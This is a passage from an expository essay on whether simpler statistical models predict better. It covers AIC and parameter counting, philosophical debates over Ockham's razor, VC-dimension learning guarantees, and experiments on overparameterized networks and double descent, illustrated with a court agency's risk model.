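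That factor is less overwhelming than it sounds, because likelihoods multiply across observations. With 1,000 independent observations, the Ptolemaic system could match it by making each observation about 2% more probable on average. If the noise is normal, this means reducing the total squared error by an amount equal to 4% of what the noise alone contributes. Choosing between the two systems therefore requires comparing how well they fit real observations, as well as considering the penalty.

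The count of 20 is also open to question. If one of the four parameters is a circle's radius, some radii are redundant because they don't affect where anything appears in the sky. For each of Ptolemy's five planets, only the ratio of the two radii matters. Copernicus's planets share the earth's orbit as a common scale, so his model has fewer redundant radii. Excluding the redundant radii from both models reduces the difference from 20 parameters to 15, and the factor from 485 million to about 3.3 million.

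Norton raises a deeper doubt about whether noise made the choice between the two systems difficult. If the systems fit equally well, the 20 extra parameters would increase the Ptolemaic system's total expected squared error by 20 times the noise variance. Over 1,000 observations, that is about 2% of the noise variance per observation, and the absolute increase approaches zero as measurements improve. It is hard to believe that the Copernican system was superior only by this margin, or that perfect instruments would have made the two equal.

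John Worrall's explanation, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation*, doesn't depend on noise. Planets sometimes appear to move backwards against the stars. If the earth moves too, this has to happen whenever it passes another planet or another planet passes it, so the backward motion follows from the central idea of Copernicus's theory. Ptolemy's central idea doesn't imply it, so he had to add circles, called epicycles, to accommodate it. Counting parameters captures this difference, but the penalty per parameter comes from a theorem about random error and has little to do with why the difference matters.

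### Families built to fit

Forster and Sober also raised a problem for their own approach, which they called the sub-family problem. One form of it is Norton's cheat from the previous section, which builds a fitted value into a family so that it no longer counts as a parameter. In the extreme form, someone fits a cubic and presents the best curve, with all four numbers filled in, as a family of its own. This family has no adjustable parameters, so it gets no penalty, and it fits as well as any cubic can. It will therefore always get a better AIC score than the families of lines, parabolas or cubics.

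Forster and Sober's solution begins with a kitchen scale that reads 7 kg. Someone tosses a coin and adds 10 kg to the reading for heads or subtracts 10 kg for tails. The additions and subtractions cancel over many tosses, so the altered reading is statistically unbiased. But anyone who saw the coin land heads knows that 17 kg is an overestimate. Forster and Sober argue that, similarly, the score of a fixed curve is right on average but is likely to be too favourable when the curve lies very close to the data.

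Fatollahi and Alishahi think this goes too far, because it would make us suspicious of any simple family that fits extremely well. Suppose a theory had singled out the curve 5x³ + 6x² + 2x + 7 before anyone collected data, and the best-fitting cubic then turned out to be that curve. This would be a great success for the theory, yet the curve's AIC would be the same as if someone had copied it from the data.

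With other data, the theorist would have kept her curve and seen it fit less well, whereas the copyist would have written down a different curve and had another excellent fit. Only the copyist's procedure produces an inflated score every time. Fatollahi and Alishahi checked this with simulated data sets of 100 points each. They report scores on the log L − k scale, where higher is better and a copied cubic beats the cubic family by exactly four. On average the copied curve's score was too high by 3.9991, almost exactly the size of its lead. They then took a fixed curve, chosen in advance to be near the truth, and looked only at the data sets where it lay close to the best cubic. Here the average lead was 3.2 and the average overestimate only 0.43, so most of the lead was genuine.

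They conclude that AIC and BIC are reliable only if we have a reason, independent of the current data, to consider each candidate family. This rules out trying large numbers of candidates just to see which ones fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a study that compared many kinds of infant training, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting. With so many pairs, the investigators were likely to find some high correlations by chance.

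Efron's effective degrees of freedom support the same conclusion, because they measure how much the fitted values would have changed with different outcomes. Nobody can work this out from the finished formula alone. A vendor might offer the court agency a five-input scorecard with its points already set. If the vendor set the points using another county's cases, the agency can treat the scorecard as having no parameters fitted to its own files. If the vendor tuned the points on the agency's own 2,000 cases, the agency must count every number the tuning affected.

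### Why a prediction made in advance is reassuring

Scientists debated a related question long before anyone counted parameters. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell held that successful predictions give a theory special support. John Stuart Mill replied that they mainly impress "the ignorant vulgar". Some later philosophers went further than Whewell and claimed that data used to build a theory cannot support it at all.

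Colin Howson refuted the extreme version with an urn of black and white tickets. Someone draws many tickets, putting each one back, and then proposes that the share of black tickets in the urn is close to the share in her draws. She built the hypothesis from the data, yet the data still support it very well. She was estimating only one unknown number from many draws, so there was little risk of overfitting.

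Christopher Hitchcock and Sober (2004) give a more limited defence of prediction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. In their example, Penny Predictor builds a theory from the first part of a data set and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator sees all the data before building a theory to fit them. If we can examine both theories and compute their AIC scores, Hitchcock and Sober see no further reason to care whether a theory predicted the data or was built to fit them. But if we don't know what the theories say or how Penny and Annie arrived at them, Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit the data she started from, and we have no such evidence about Annie.

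In the curve-fitting exercise, a cubic fitted the first four measurements perfectly, but the fifth showed that it had overfitted. A new measurement will usually reveal overfitting in this way, but Annie has none left to test her curve against. Even if her curve passes through all five points exactly, we can't tell from that whether she overfitted.

Hitchcock and Sober's exception for theories we can examine needs a qualification in light of Fatollahi and Alishahi's work. We can't compute a trustworthy AIC from a formula alone, because we also need to know which of its numbers came from the data. So a theory's history may still matter after we have examined it.

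Hitchcock and Sober don't say how often real science resembles each of their cases, but the agency's position is often like that of someone who hears only about Penny's success. A vendor who keeps a network secret can still let it predict next month's missed court dates. If the vendor submits one network and it does well, the agency has good evidence against overfitting, even without knowing how many parameters the network has. If the vendor tries fifty networks on the same month's cases and reports the best, the reported score is again partly a result of accommodation.

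### Belot's dilemma

Held-out predictions can reveal overfitting without any count of parameters, so the count may be irrelevant. In *Sober as a Judge*, Belot (2016) develops this doubt into a dilemma for Sober, starting with the example of a coin.

The usual way to estimate a coin's chance of heads is to take the share of heads so far. Belot invents a perverse alternative, which discards every prime-numbered toss (the 2nd, 3rd, 5th, 7th and so on) and takes the share of heads among the rest. Both methods converge on the true chance in the long run, but only the perverse one depends on the order of the tosses. If the first five tosses are tails, heads, tails, heads, tails, it uses only the first and fourth and estimates one half. If they are heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, it estimates 1, although both sequences contain two heads. If long-run convergence makes a method good, and a good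 method's use or neglect of something shows whether it is relevant, then the order of the tosses is both relevant and irrelevant.

Belot sees the same structure in Sober's case for parsimony. AIC estimates predictive accuracy well in large samples, and it counts parameters, so the number of parameters seems relevant. But leave-one-out cross-validation doesn't count parameters, and it agrees with AIC in large samples for a wide class of problems, so the same reasoning would make the number of parameters irrelevant.

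Sober could deny that good behaviour in large samples is enough to make a method good. Belot notes that *Ockham's Razors* already says something like this, since an estimate can be right on average and still vary wildly from one sample to the next. But Sober would then need a further standard that favours methods that count parameters. Belot doubts that there is one, because AIC and cross-validation are also equally efficient in a wide range of cases. In Belot's view, Sober must either accept that parsimony is both relevant and irrelevant to model selection or admit that nobody has yet shown it to be either.

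Sober responded in the same volume of the journal *Metascience*, in *Replies to Kristin Andrews's, Gordon Belot's, and Patrick Forber's reviews* (2016), whose references include Stone's proof of this agreement. The reason the two methods agree greatly weakens the dilemma, at least for least squares. We can cross-validate a least-squares fit without refitting it each time a point is left out, because each held-out miss equals the ordinary training miss divided by 1 − h, where h is the point's leverage. Leverage measures how far the fitted value at a point moves when the measurement there moves by one unit. The leverages add up to k, the number of parameters.

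In the five-point exercise, a line fitted to all the points misses by 0.48 on average and a cubic by 0.46. The line's leverages add up to 2 and the cubic's to 4. At each end of the cubic the leverage h is 69/70, so dividing by 1 − h turns a training miss of one seventh into a held-out miss of 10. The same division raises the average miss to about 0.7 for the line and 5.3 for the cubic. In a large sample where every leverage is small, it adds about 2ks² to the total squared error, which is AIC's correction.

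So cross-validation does penalize parameters, although nobody has to count them. Counting them still gives real information about how much worse the predictions will get. Belot still has a point, since parameters appear from the algebra to matter only because they let each measurement pull the curve towards itself. In ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients, the leverages add up to less than the number of parameters, so the raw count overstates how much worse the predictions will get.

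### Norton's background facts and the case for a deeper razor

Norton reaches a more general conclusion, that simplicity is never evidence in itself and only stands in for facts about the problem. Suppose a bus arrives at 11:58, 12:04 and 12:02 on three days. We could say that it comes at roughly 12:00, or that it follows a three-day cycle of those exact times. The cycle fits the data perfectly, but we would still reject it. Our knowledge of how buses run can explain why, without any appeal to simplicity. If we knew that the depot rotated three drivers, each with a different route to the stop, the cycle would be a reasonable guess.

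He also shows how a penalty for complexity can arise without anyone intending it. If three points lie on the line y = x, many cubics also pass through them, so the points don't determine which cubic is right. To get a unique answer, we can score each family by the number of points it hits minus its number of parameters, and require a score of at least zero. The line scores 3 − 2 = 1 and the cubics score 3 − 4 = −1, so the rule favours the simpler family even though we wanted only uniqueness. Norton thinks that AIC works in the same way. Akaike sought good average performance under certain assumptions, which did not include the simplicity of nature, and readers later recognised one term in the result as a reward for simplicity.

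Sober can accept most of this. He too insists that a parsimony argument depends on empirical assumptions that may fail in the next case. The disagreement is mainly about whether counting parameters deserves any credit for being useful. In its favour, a very wide range of problems share the background facts behind AIC. The same penalty of one unit of log-likelihood per parameter applies to coin tosses, crop yields and missed court dates, provided the noise and the model families are of the right kind. A statistician can learn the rule once and check its assumptions each time, without a new theory of simplicity for every subject.

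Norton also says that the usual justification understates what AIC does, because the criterion is designed to find the true probability distribution and not merely an accurate one. This claim depends on his assumption that the family contains the true distribution, which the least-squares version of the correction doesn't need. Sober's emphasis on accuracy is more useful for the agency, whose candidate families are surely all false.

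Other philosophers complain that Sober concedes too little to the razor. Velasco imagines creatures so afraid of people, and so good at hiding, that we would never expect to find evidence of them. He thinks we should believe they don't exist. Similarly, once vital forces had nothing left to explain, scientists concluded that there were none rather than becoming agnostic about them. Sober offers a general defence only of staying silent about such things, on the ground that a claim Y can't be less probable than Y together with X. Velasco objects that dropping any belief makes the remaining set more probable, so by this reasoning we should stay silent about everything. He suspects that the improbability of undetectable creatures is itself a form of the razor. Richard Swinburne goes much further and calls the principle of simplicity a fundamental truth that we know without evidence.

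Velasco may well be right about hidden creatures, but the point has little bearing on predictive models. If an entity makes no difference to what we observe, removing it changes no predictions and so leaves accuracy the same. Extra terms in a regression can reduce accuracy because they do change the predictions.

### Kelly's argument from fewer reversals

Kevin Kelly argues that preferring simplicity is the most efficient way to get to the truth. He defends the razor without assigning probabilities to theories or claiming that simple ones predict better.

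Suppose a physicist receives more and more precise measurements and must say at each stage whether a relationship is straight or slightly bent. Precise enough measurements will reveal any bend, but no finite set of measurements can rule out a bend too small for them to detect. If she says "straight" until a bend appears, she will change her mind at most once.

If she starts with "bent" instead and the measurements keep looking straight, she must eventually switch to "straight". Otherwise, she will never reach the truth if the relationship is straight. But after she switches, a very small bend may show up and force her back to "bent". She will then have changed her mind twice, while a physicist who started with "straight", the simpler answer, would change her mind at most once. This advantage of starting with "straight" doesn't make it any more probable that the relationship is straight.

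Steel reports that Sober quickly dismisses this approach for two reasons. It tests hypotheses one at a time, whereas statistical testing always compares them, and it requires a scientist either to accept or to reject a hypothesis. Steel agrees that Kelly's extension to noisy data was still a work in progress, but points out that some questions don't depend on noise, and suggests the choice between Copernicus and Ptolemy as an example. He finds the second objection unfair because choosing the family with the better AIC is also an all-or-nothing choice. Kelly complains that Sober's two paradigms rely on probabilistic assumptions that are often hard to justify and sometimes beg the question.

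Kelly's argument may suit the Copernican case better than AIC does, but it is less helpful to an agency that must send out reminders next month. The physicist who says "straight" may be wrong for a very long time, and the argument puts no limit on how long or on how bad her predictions will be in the meantime. It gives her a reason to start with the simpler hypothesis in a continuing inquiry, but not to rely on it now.

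### What a parameter count still supports

Sober's claim about prediction is strongest when it is local and comparative. Suppose the agency decides, before looking at its files, to compare two logistic regressions, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. One uses five inputs and the other uses those five plus three more. The agency fits both to the same 2,000 cases and expects next year's cases to come from the same process. It then has reason to expect the larger model's accuracy to drop more on new cases, because that model has three extra parameters. It should prefer the smaller model unless the larger one improves the log-likelihood by more than three.

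This reason depends on the families and on how the agency fitted them. It doesn't show that the five-input formula is probably true, and it would no longer hold if the agency had chosen the five inputs by searching through several hundred on the same 2,000 cases. It also doesn't apply to the neural network, where the penalty for each extra parameter is no longer fixed.

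## What learning theory guarantees for simple model families

Akaike's penalty doesn't work for the agency's neural network. Statistical learning theory, which grew out of a 1971 paper by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, uses capacity instead of the number of parameters. Its results hold for any sample size and any pattern of noise, and they limit how far a fitted model's error on old cases can be from its error on new ones. But they only limit this difference, usually loosely, whereas AIC estimates it.

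### From one model to a hundred

The simplest problem in the theory is sorting cases into two groups, such as people who will come to court and people who won't. A model's true risk is the probability that it gets a new case wrong. Its empirical error is the share of cases in a sample that it gets wrong, which is called training error when the sample is the one used to fit the model. The theory assumes only that old and new cases are drawn independently from the same process.

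If someone chooses a model before seeing any data, its mistakes on m cases behave like tosses of a biased coin. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its empirical error differs from its true risk by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²). With 1,000 cases and an ε of 0.064, this bound is about 1 in 2,000.

The agency, however, chooses its model after seeing the data, and the model with the lowest training error out of 100 may have done so well by chance. The agency therefore needs all 100 training errors to be close to the true risks at once. The probability that at least one of them is off by more than 0.064 is at most 100 times 1 in 2,000, or 5%. So with at least 95% probability, every model's training error is within 0.064 of its true risk, including that of whichever model the agency picks. A family has the uniform convergence property if, for any margin and any level of confidence,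 some sample size is large enough to give this kind of guarantee whatever process generates the data.

For a family of N models, the same reasoning shows that with probability at least 1 − δ, no gap is larger than

√((ln N + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)

With 1,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the limits are:

| Models in the family | Example | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | A list of 100 models | 0.064 |
| 2²⁰ (about a million) | Scorecards that give each of five yes-or-no inputs between 0 and 15 points, with a fixed threshold | 0.094 |
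| 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | Tables with 1,000 rows, each marked "flag" or "don't flag" | 0.59 |

Going from 100 models to a million adds only 0.03 to the limit, because the limit depends on the logarithm of the number of models. The limit for the tables is useless because a table with no training mistakes could still do worse than a coin toss on new cases.

The limit also restricts how much worse the chosen model can be than the best one in its family. Suppose the agency picks the scorecard with the lowest training error, a rule known as empirical risk minimization. Its true risk is at most 0.094 above its training error. Its training error is no higher than that of the scorecard with the lowest true risk, and that scorecard's training error is at most 0.094 above its true risk. The true risk of the agency's choice is therefore at most 0.19 above the lowest in the family.

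### A hundred complicated models

This calculation doesn't depend on what the models are like. If the agency's list contained 100 finished neural networks instead of 100 scorecards, the limit would still be 0.064, provided someone fixed the list before looking at the cases. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, credits this point to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who wrote in 1978 that simplicity was "only incidental" to such arguments. The statistician Cosma Shalizi gives an example in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*. He numbers all possible rules and keeps only those whose serial number is a prime no larger than the sample size. As the sample grows, most of the rules he keeps are very long programs, but the guarantee still holds because there are few of them.

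Simple models usually get a low limit because there are also few of them. If we write rules in a code of zeros and ones, there are fewer than 2²⁰ codes with 19 digits or fewer, so the family of all rules that short has a limit of 0.094. "Occam's Razor", a 1987 paper by Anselm Blumer and three colleagues, used this kind of counting to prove that a method which finds a sufficiently short rule consistent with the data will probably predict well. Many computer scientists took this as a justification of Occam's razor.

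Herrmann (2020), in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, responded to Blumer's theorem with a very similar one about complex rules. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the kind of guarantee given above.) His theorem uses an equally small set made up of the most complex rules. He argues that if Blumer's theorem supports Ockham's razor, this one supports an "Anti-Occam's Razor".

Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, object that there may be no most complex rules, since a rule can have infinitely many representations. They also point out that a small set of rules is useful only if it contains one that fits. Someone who starts with the shortest rules and gradually allows longer ones will eventually reach the true rule, if the code can express it, whereas a blindly picked set of long rules may never include it. Yet they agree with Herrmann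 that none of this makes short rules more likely to be true. Length is a convenient way to order the possibilities, but in principle another ordering with a definite starting point would also work. This seems right, and it means that Blumer's theorem supports searching short rules first but gives no reason to think they are more likely to be true.

### Shattering

Counting models doesn't work for most families, because they contain infinitely many. The rule "flag everyone younger than t", for example, has a different version for every value of t. But on any given sample, many of these versions flag the same people, so we can count the distinct patterns of flags instead.

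If two people are aged 20 and 40, we can move t to flag neither, both, or only the 20-year-old, but never only the 40-year-old. With only one person, we can produce both possible answers, yes and no. A family shatters a set of cases if its members can produce every possible pattern of yes and no on that set. Its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set it can shatter. The age rule can shatter one person but not two, so its VC dimension is 1.

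Now suppose the agency plots people by age and number of missed dates, and flags everyone on one side of a straight line. If three people form a triangle on the plot, a line can separate any one of them from the other two, and a line off to the side flags all or none, so lines can produce all eight patterns. If four people are at the corners of a square, no line can flag two opposite corners and leave out the other two. Every other arrangement of four also has some pattern that lines can't produce, so the VC dimension of this family is 3.

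A family needs at least 2ᵏ members to shatter k cases, so the million scorecards have a VC dimension of at most 20. An infinite family can also have a small VC dimension, as the lines do. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that a family has the uniform convergence property if and only if its VC dimension is finite. The limit on the gap is then a constant times √((V + ln(1/δ)) / m), where V is the VC dimension, so quadrupling the number of cases halves the limit.

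The sine curves y = sin(αx) have only one parameter, α, but their VC dimension is infinite. Take three cases, at x = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and say that a curve flags a case when the sine there is negative. To choose which cases are flagged, start with 1, add 10 to flag the first case, 100 to flag the second and 1,000 to flag the third, then multiply the total by π to get α. For example, α = 101π flags only the second case. The values of αx are then 10.1π, 1.01π and 0.101π, and only the second has a negative sine. This method produces all eight patterns of flags, and it extends to any number of cases. So even if a sine curve fits 1,000 such cases perfectly, we have no reason to expect it to get the next one right.

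### Why keep the family simple?

Sterkenburg bases his "core argument" for simplicity on this theorem. Anyone who wants a guarantee that holds whatever process generates the data must choose a family with finite VC dimension, and the lower the dimension, the stronger the guarantee. He argues that people should want such guarantees and should therefore keep the family simple. He calls this a means-ends argument because it recommends simplicity as a means to the guarantee, and it doesn't claim that simple families are more likely to contain the truth.

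Taken to its extreme, the argument would absurdly favor a family containing a single model, such as "flag nobody". That model's training error is an excellent guide to its true risk, but it will miss everyone who fails to turn up. Sterkenburg therefore describes the guarantee as model-relative. Under it, the agency will probably find nearly the best model in the family it chose, but the guarantee doesn't cover how good that best model is.

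The theory also provides no way to choose the family. According to the no-free-lunch theorems, for every family there are processes on which picking its best-fitting member works badly, while another family would have worked well. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos concluded that no general argument for preferring simpler models can succeed. Sterkenburg accepts that simplicity has no absolute justification, but replies that everyone starts with some beliefs. The agency already has beliefs about why people miss court, and according to the theory it should express them in the simplest family they allow.

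That advice is of little use when the agency knows too little to rule out many models, which is the usual situation in deep learning. A network with a million weights, each stored in 32 binary digits, belongs to a family of up to 2 to the power of 32 million models. The finite-family formula would need about 4.4 billion cases to bring the gap down to 0.05. With fewer cases, the theorem can't guarantee a gap that small, but the network won't necessarily overfit. Some networks fit their training data perfectly and still predict well.

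### Trading fit for simplicity

In a sequel with the same title, Sterkenburg (2026) considers people who won't commit to one small family. They can use structural risk minimization, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis published in 1974. The method orders several families before anyone sees the data and gives each its own limit on the gap between training error and error on new data. It then picks the model with the lowest sum of training error and limit. Like AIC, it adds a penalty to a measure of fit, but it bases the penalty on the family's capacity.

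Suppose the agency first considers 100 scorecards already used in other counties, then the full set of a million, which includes those 100. It can split the 5% risk equally between the two limits so that both hold together with 95% probability. This raises the limit slightly, from 0.064 to 0.067 for the first 100 and from 0.094 to 0.096 for the full set. A scorecard from outside the first 100 is then chosen only if it makes at least 29 fewer mistakes on the 1,000 training cases than the best of the first 100.

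Sterkenburg argues that the agency has much to gain and little to lose by favouring the first 100, even though the best scorecard may well be elsewhere. If the best of the million scorecards is among the first 100, structural risk minimization guarantees a choice within 0.134 of it, compared with 0.187 for choosing by fit alone. If it is not, the guarantee is 0.191 instead of 0.187. The contrast is larger with more families. In his example of 100 nested families with VC dimensions from 1 to 100, the limit for the 25th is about half the limit for all the families treated as one, while the limit for the last is only about 2% worse.

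Smaller losses do little to reassure someone who already finds a guarantee of 0.187 too weak. Sterkenburg replies that the agency can usually tell which situation it is in. If the method picks a model from an early family and its training error is low, its true risk is probably low too. A high training error, or a model from a family late in the order, is a reason to reconsider the families.

He also proves that fit alone is not enough when the whole collection has infinite VC dimension. For any benchmark model in the collection and every large enough sample size m, he constructs a process with 2m equally likely cases, on each of which the benchmark is right two-thirds of the time. Minimizing training error then fits some of the noise. With probability above 1 in 45, the chosen model's true risk is at least 1/48 higher than the benchmark's, and neither number shrinks as the sample grows.

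### Does this assume a simple world?

In *Simple Models in Complex Worlds*, Bargagli Stoffi, Cevolani and Gnecco (2022) argue that preferring simpler models can slow learning. According to Sterkenburg, they compare structural risk minimization on a simple and a complex family with choosing by fit alone from the two families combined. For each method, they prove an upper limit on the number of cases it needs to pick a model from the right family. The limit is lower for structural risk minimization if the truth lies in the simple family, and lower for fit alone if it lies in the complex one. This might suggest that the preference helps only when the facts happen to suit it, as Norton concludes about simplicity in general.

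Sterkenburg thinks "provably slows down" may be too strong, because the numbers of cases the two methods actually need could be in a different order from these upper limits. He accepts that the guarantees are better in some worlds than in others, but the agency doesn't need to believe that its own world is a favourable one. He quotes the statistician Peter Grünwald, who says that a learning method is a strategy, and so can be "clever" or "stupid" but not true or false. Herrmann, who attacked the earlier argument from short rules, now agrees with him on this. In their joint paper, Sterkenburg and colleagues maintain that neither the advice to keep families simple nor the advice to trade fit for simplicity assumes that simpler models are more likely to be accurate.

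In practice the two sides are closer than they sound, since both accept that the order of the families matters and that the theory can't supply it. Sterkenburg adds that the stakes are lopsided. He acknowledges gaps in his case. He has no proof that every method with such guarantees must trade fit for simplicity, and he mentions cross-validation as a possible exception. The guarantees also describe how often a procedure succeeds over many possible samples, so applying them to one scorecard takes a further step. They give the agency a reason to trust a scorecard's training score more than a network's, but no reason to think the scorecard is more accurate.

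### What fresh cases can do instead

The agency can avoid the question of capacity by testing its model on fresh cases after finishing it. The family under test then has only one member, so with 1,000 fresh cases and δ = 0.05, the formula limits the gap between test error and true risk to 0.043. The same limit applies to a five-input scorecard, a network with millions of weights and a sine curve with an enormous α. It is tighter than the limit of 0.094 on the gap between training error and true risk for the million scorecards.

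A test of this size still can't show which of two closely matched models is better. If the agency tests the scorecard and the network on the same 1,000 cases, the limit that covers both is 4.7 percentage points, more than twice the network's lead of two percentage points. Lowering the limit for a single model to one percentage point would take about 18,400 cases.

Simplicity helps more when cases are scarce. Suppose the agency has only 200. If it sets aside 100 for testing, the limit for the finished model is 0.136, but only 100 cases remain for fitting. If it uses all 200 to choose from a list of 100 scorecards, the limit for the chosen scorecard's training error is 0.144, which is nearly as good without holding back any cases. For the million scorecards, the limit would be 0.21.

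A small family also protects against errors from reusing a test. If a vendor tries 100 networks on the same 1,000 test cases and reports the best, the limit goes back up to 0.064. Revising one network repeatedly can raise it further. If a developer makes 20 revisions by a fixed plan and learns after each only whether the score went up, the answers could come out in 2²⁰ ways, each leading to a different final network, so the safe limit is 0.094. If the developer sees the exact score each time, the limit is about 0.27. Someone who only chooses from the same 100 scorecards keeps the limit of 0.064, no matter how often they look at the test.

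Unrepresentative test cases are a harder problem. If the training cases come from every courthouse in the county and the test cases from only one, a low-capacity family's training error may be the better guide to performance across the county. Neither guarantee covers distribution shift, such as when next year's defendants differ from those in the files. A simple model might still predict better than a complex one then, but these theorems give no reason to expect it.

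## Experiments on complex models that fit their data perfectly and still predict well

Learning theory gives guarantees for model families with low capacity, but this doesn't mean that models from other families predict badly. Many people have believed the stronger rule that the simpler of two models with the same training error will usually do better on new data. Experiments can test this rule by changing a model's complexity while keeping its training error the same.

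In 1999 Pedro Domingos pointed out that people use "Occam's razor" for two different rules. The first is to prefer the simpler of two models that predict new data equally well, because simplicity is desirable in itself, mainly because it makes a model easier to understand. The second is to prefer the simpler of two models that fit the training data equally well, because it will probably predict better. Domingos accepted the first rule and rejected the second. The court agency could follow the first rule by choosing the scorecard whenever it ties with the network on new cases. The experiments below concern the second rule.

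### Extra branches on a decision tree

A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions, such as whether a person is under 25, and makes the same prediction for all cases that reach the same endpoint, or leaf. C4.5, a widely used program for growing trees, stops adding questions once the tree fits the training data adequately. Some leaves therefore cover combinations of inputs that no training case has, and the predictions for those combinations are a by-product of where the program stopped.

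*Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor* (Webb, 1996) describes a program that finds these empty regions and checks whether similar cases support a different prediction. In the paper's example, an empty region belongs to a leaf with three training cases, all positive. But the region also lies in a range of another input where all five training cases are negative. The program scores a label by (P + 1)/(T + 2), where T is the number of relevant cases and P is the number with that label. Positive scores 4/5, or 0.80, and negative scores 6/7, or 0.86, so the program adds a branch that makes the region negative. The larger tree classifies every training case as before.

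Webb used 13 data sets, most of them medical, and split each at random 100 times into 80% for training and 20% for testing. He extended both the full trees and the trees that C4.5 had pruned, which gave 26 comparisons. The extended trees were significantly more accurate in 15 of them and significantly less accurate in two, both on the same thyroid data. The extended trees typically had about 50% more nodes. The gains in accuracy were small, and the largest was from 72.8% to 74.4% on a set of heart patients.

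The count of 15 to two somewhat overstates the evidence, because each data set appears twice and three of them describe the same patients. It is still hard to reconcile with the rule that simpler trees usually predict better. But it doesn't show that complexity itself helps, because Webb placed his branches on the assumption that similar cases tend to belong to the same class, and there is no reason to expect randomly placed branches to do as well. Webb also describes experiments on artificial problems, in which Murphy and Pazzani found in 1994 that the simplest trees consistent with the training data predicted less accurately than slightly more complex ones. Murphy's further experiments, published in 1995, showed that this result depended on the true rule, and that a preference for simple or complex trees worked well when it matched the rule's complexity.

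### Fitting random labels

Webb's trees had at most a few hundred nodes, whereas the neural networks that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* had more than a million parameters. The tests used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats and ships, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They trained each network once on the true labels and once after replacing every training label with a random one, which carries no information about new images.

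It did neither. The results below are for networks trained without any of the usual safeguards against overfitting.

| Network | Parameters | True labels: training accuracy | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 100% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
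| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 100% | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

The Inception network had a gap of 14 percentage points between training and test accuracy with true labels, and 90 points with random ones. Its capacity was the same both times, so low capacity can't explain the smaller gap. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that this holds even if training only ever reaches a small, simple part of the model family. If that part had low capacity, the network could not have fitted the random labels, and its training error would have been high.

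The table also shows that the number of parameters is a poor guide to test accuracy among networks of roughly the same size. All four fitted the true labels perfectly, yet their test accuracy ranged from 50.5% to 85.8%, and the largest was one of the two worst. Inception and AlexNet are built to detect the same small patterns in every part of an image, which suits photographs, while the fully connected networks are not.

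Zhang and colleagues then added regularizers, which are techniques meant to limit overfitting. Using two of them, weight decay (which penalizes large weights) and training on randomly cropped images, raised Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.8% to 89.1%. Regularizers mattered more on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, where a larger Inception network scored 77.8% with them and 59.8% without. But guessing would have scored 0.1%, so most of the network's accuracy did not depend on them. Regularizers also did not prevent memorization, since a network trained with two of them still fitted 91% of ImageNet's training images when the labels were random.

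When the researchers randomized only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks still learned from the correct labels while memorizing the wrong ones. This combination of a perfect fit and good predictions is now called benign interpolation.

As with the cubic, a perfect fit makes the training score useless as an estimate of accuracy. Suppose even the best possible model for predicting missed court dates would be wrong for 25% of people. A network with no training errors would then have a generalization gap of at least 25 percentage points, however many cases the agency had.

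### A second descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, studied what happens as a model grows from too small for its data to far larger than the data require. In one experiment, they fitted 10,000 images of handwritten digits using random features, which are wave-shaped functions of the pixels that are chosen at random and then held fixed. Fitting sets only one coefficient for each feature.

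As the researchers added features, test error at first fell and then rose, as textbooks predict. It peaked at 10,000 features, just enough to fit the training data exactly, where the model could not classify new digits. Beyond this interpolation threshold, test error fell again, eventually below its earlier minimum. The researchers called this pattern double descent and also found it in averages of decision trees and in networks with one hidden layer. For a network trained on 4,000 digits in ten classes, the threshold was at about 40,000 parameters, or only about 50 hidden units. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites forerunners from 1989 onwards.

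Linear regression shows why the peak occurs at the threshold. In the earlier example with normally distributed inputs, estimating k coefficients from n points added s²k/(n − k − 1) to the expected squared error of each new prediction, where s² is the noise variance. This grows very large as k approaches n. Once k is larger than n, many sets of coefficients fit perfectly. A common choice is the set with the smallest norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients. If the inputs are also independent and on the same scale, noise then adds s²n/(k − n − 1), provided k is at least n + 2. With 20 points and s² = 1:

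| Coefficients | Expected squared error added by noise |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 |
| 18 | 18 |
| 22 | 20 |
| 40 | 1.1 |
| 200 | 0.1 |

The regression with 200 coefficients fits all the noise in its training data, yet that noise hardly affects its predictions on new data. It may still predict badly, because the smallest-norm fit recovers on average only n/k (here a tenth) of each true coefficient. Extra parameters improve predictions only if they also make the real pattern easier to capture.

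Belkin and colleagues argue that this happened in their experiments because more features allowed smoother fits. In an illustration with ten data points, the norm of the fitted coefficients fell from about 695 with 40 features to 159 with 4,000, and the curve with more features looked smoother. They also prove an upper limit on the error of any perfect fit, and this limit is lower when the fitted function has a smaller norm. But the proof assumes that the true function belongs to the same mathematical space as the fitted one and that the data contain no noise, which would certainly be false of court records.

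### How gradient descent chooses among perfect fits

Researchers usually train neural networks by gradient descent, which starts from some initial weights and repeatedly changes them in the direction that reduces the error fastest. In linear regression, this produces the smallest-norm fit, even though nothing in the method explicitly requires a small norm.

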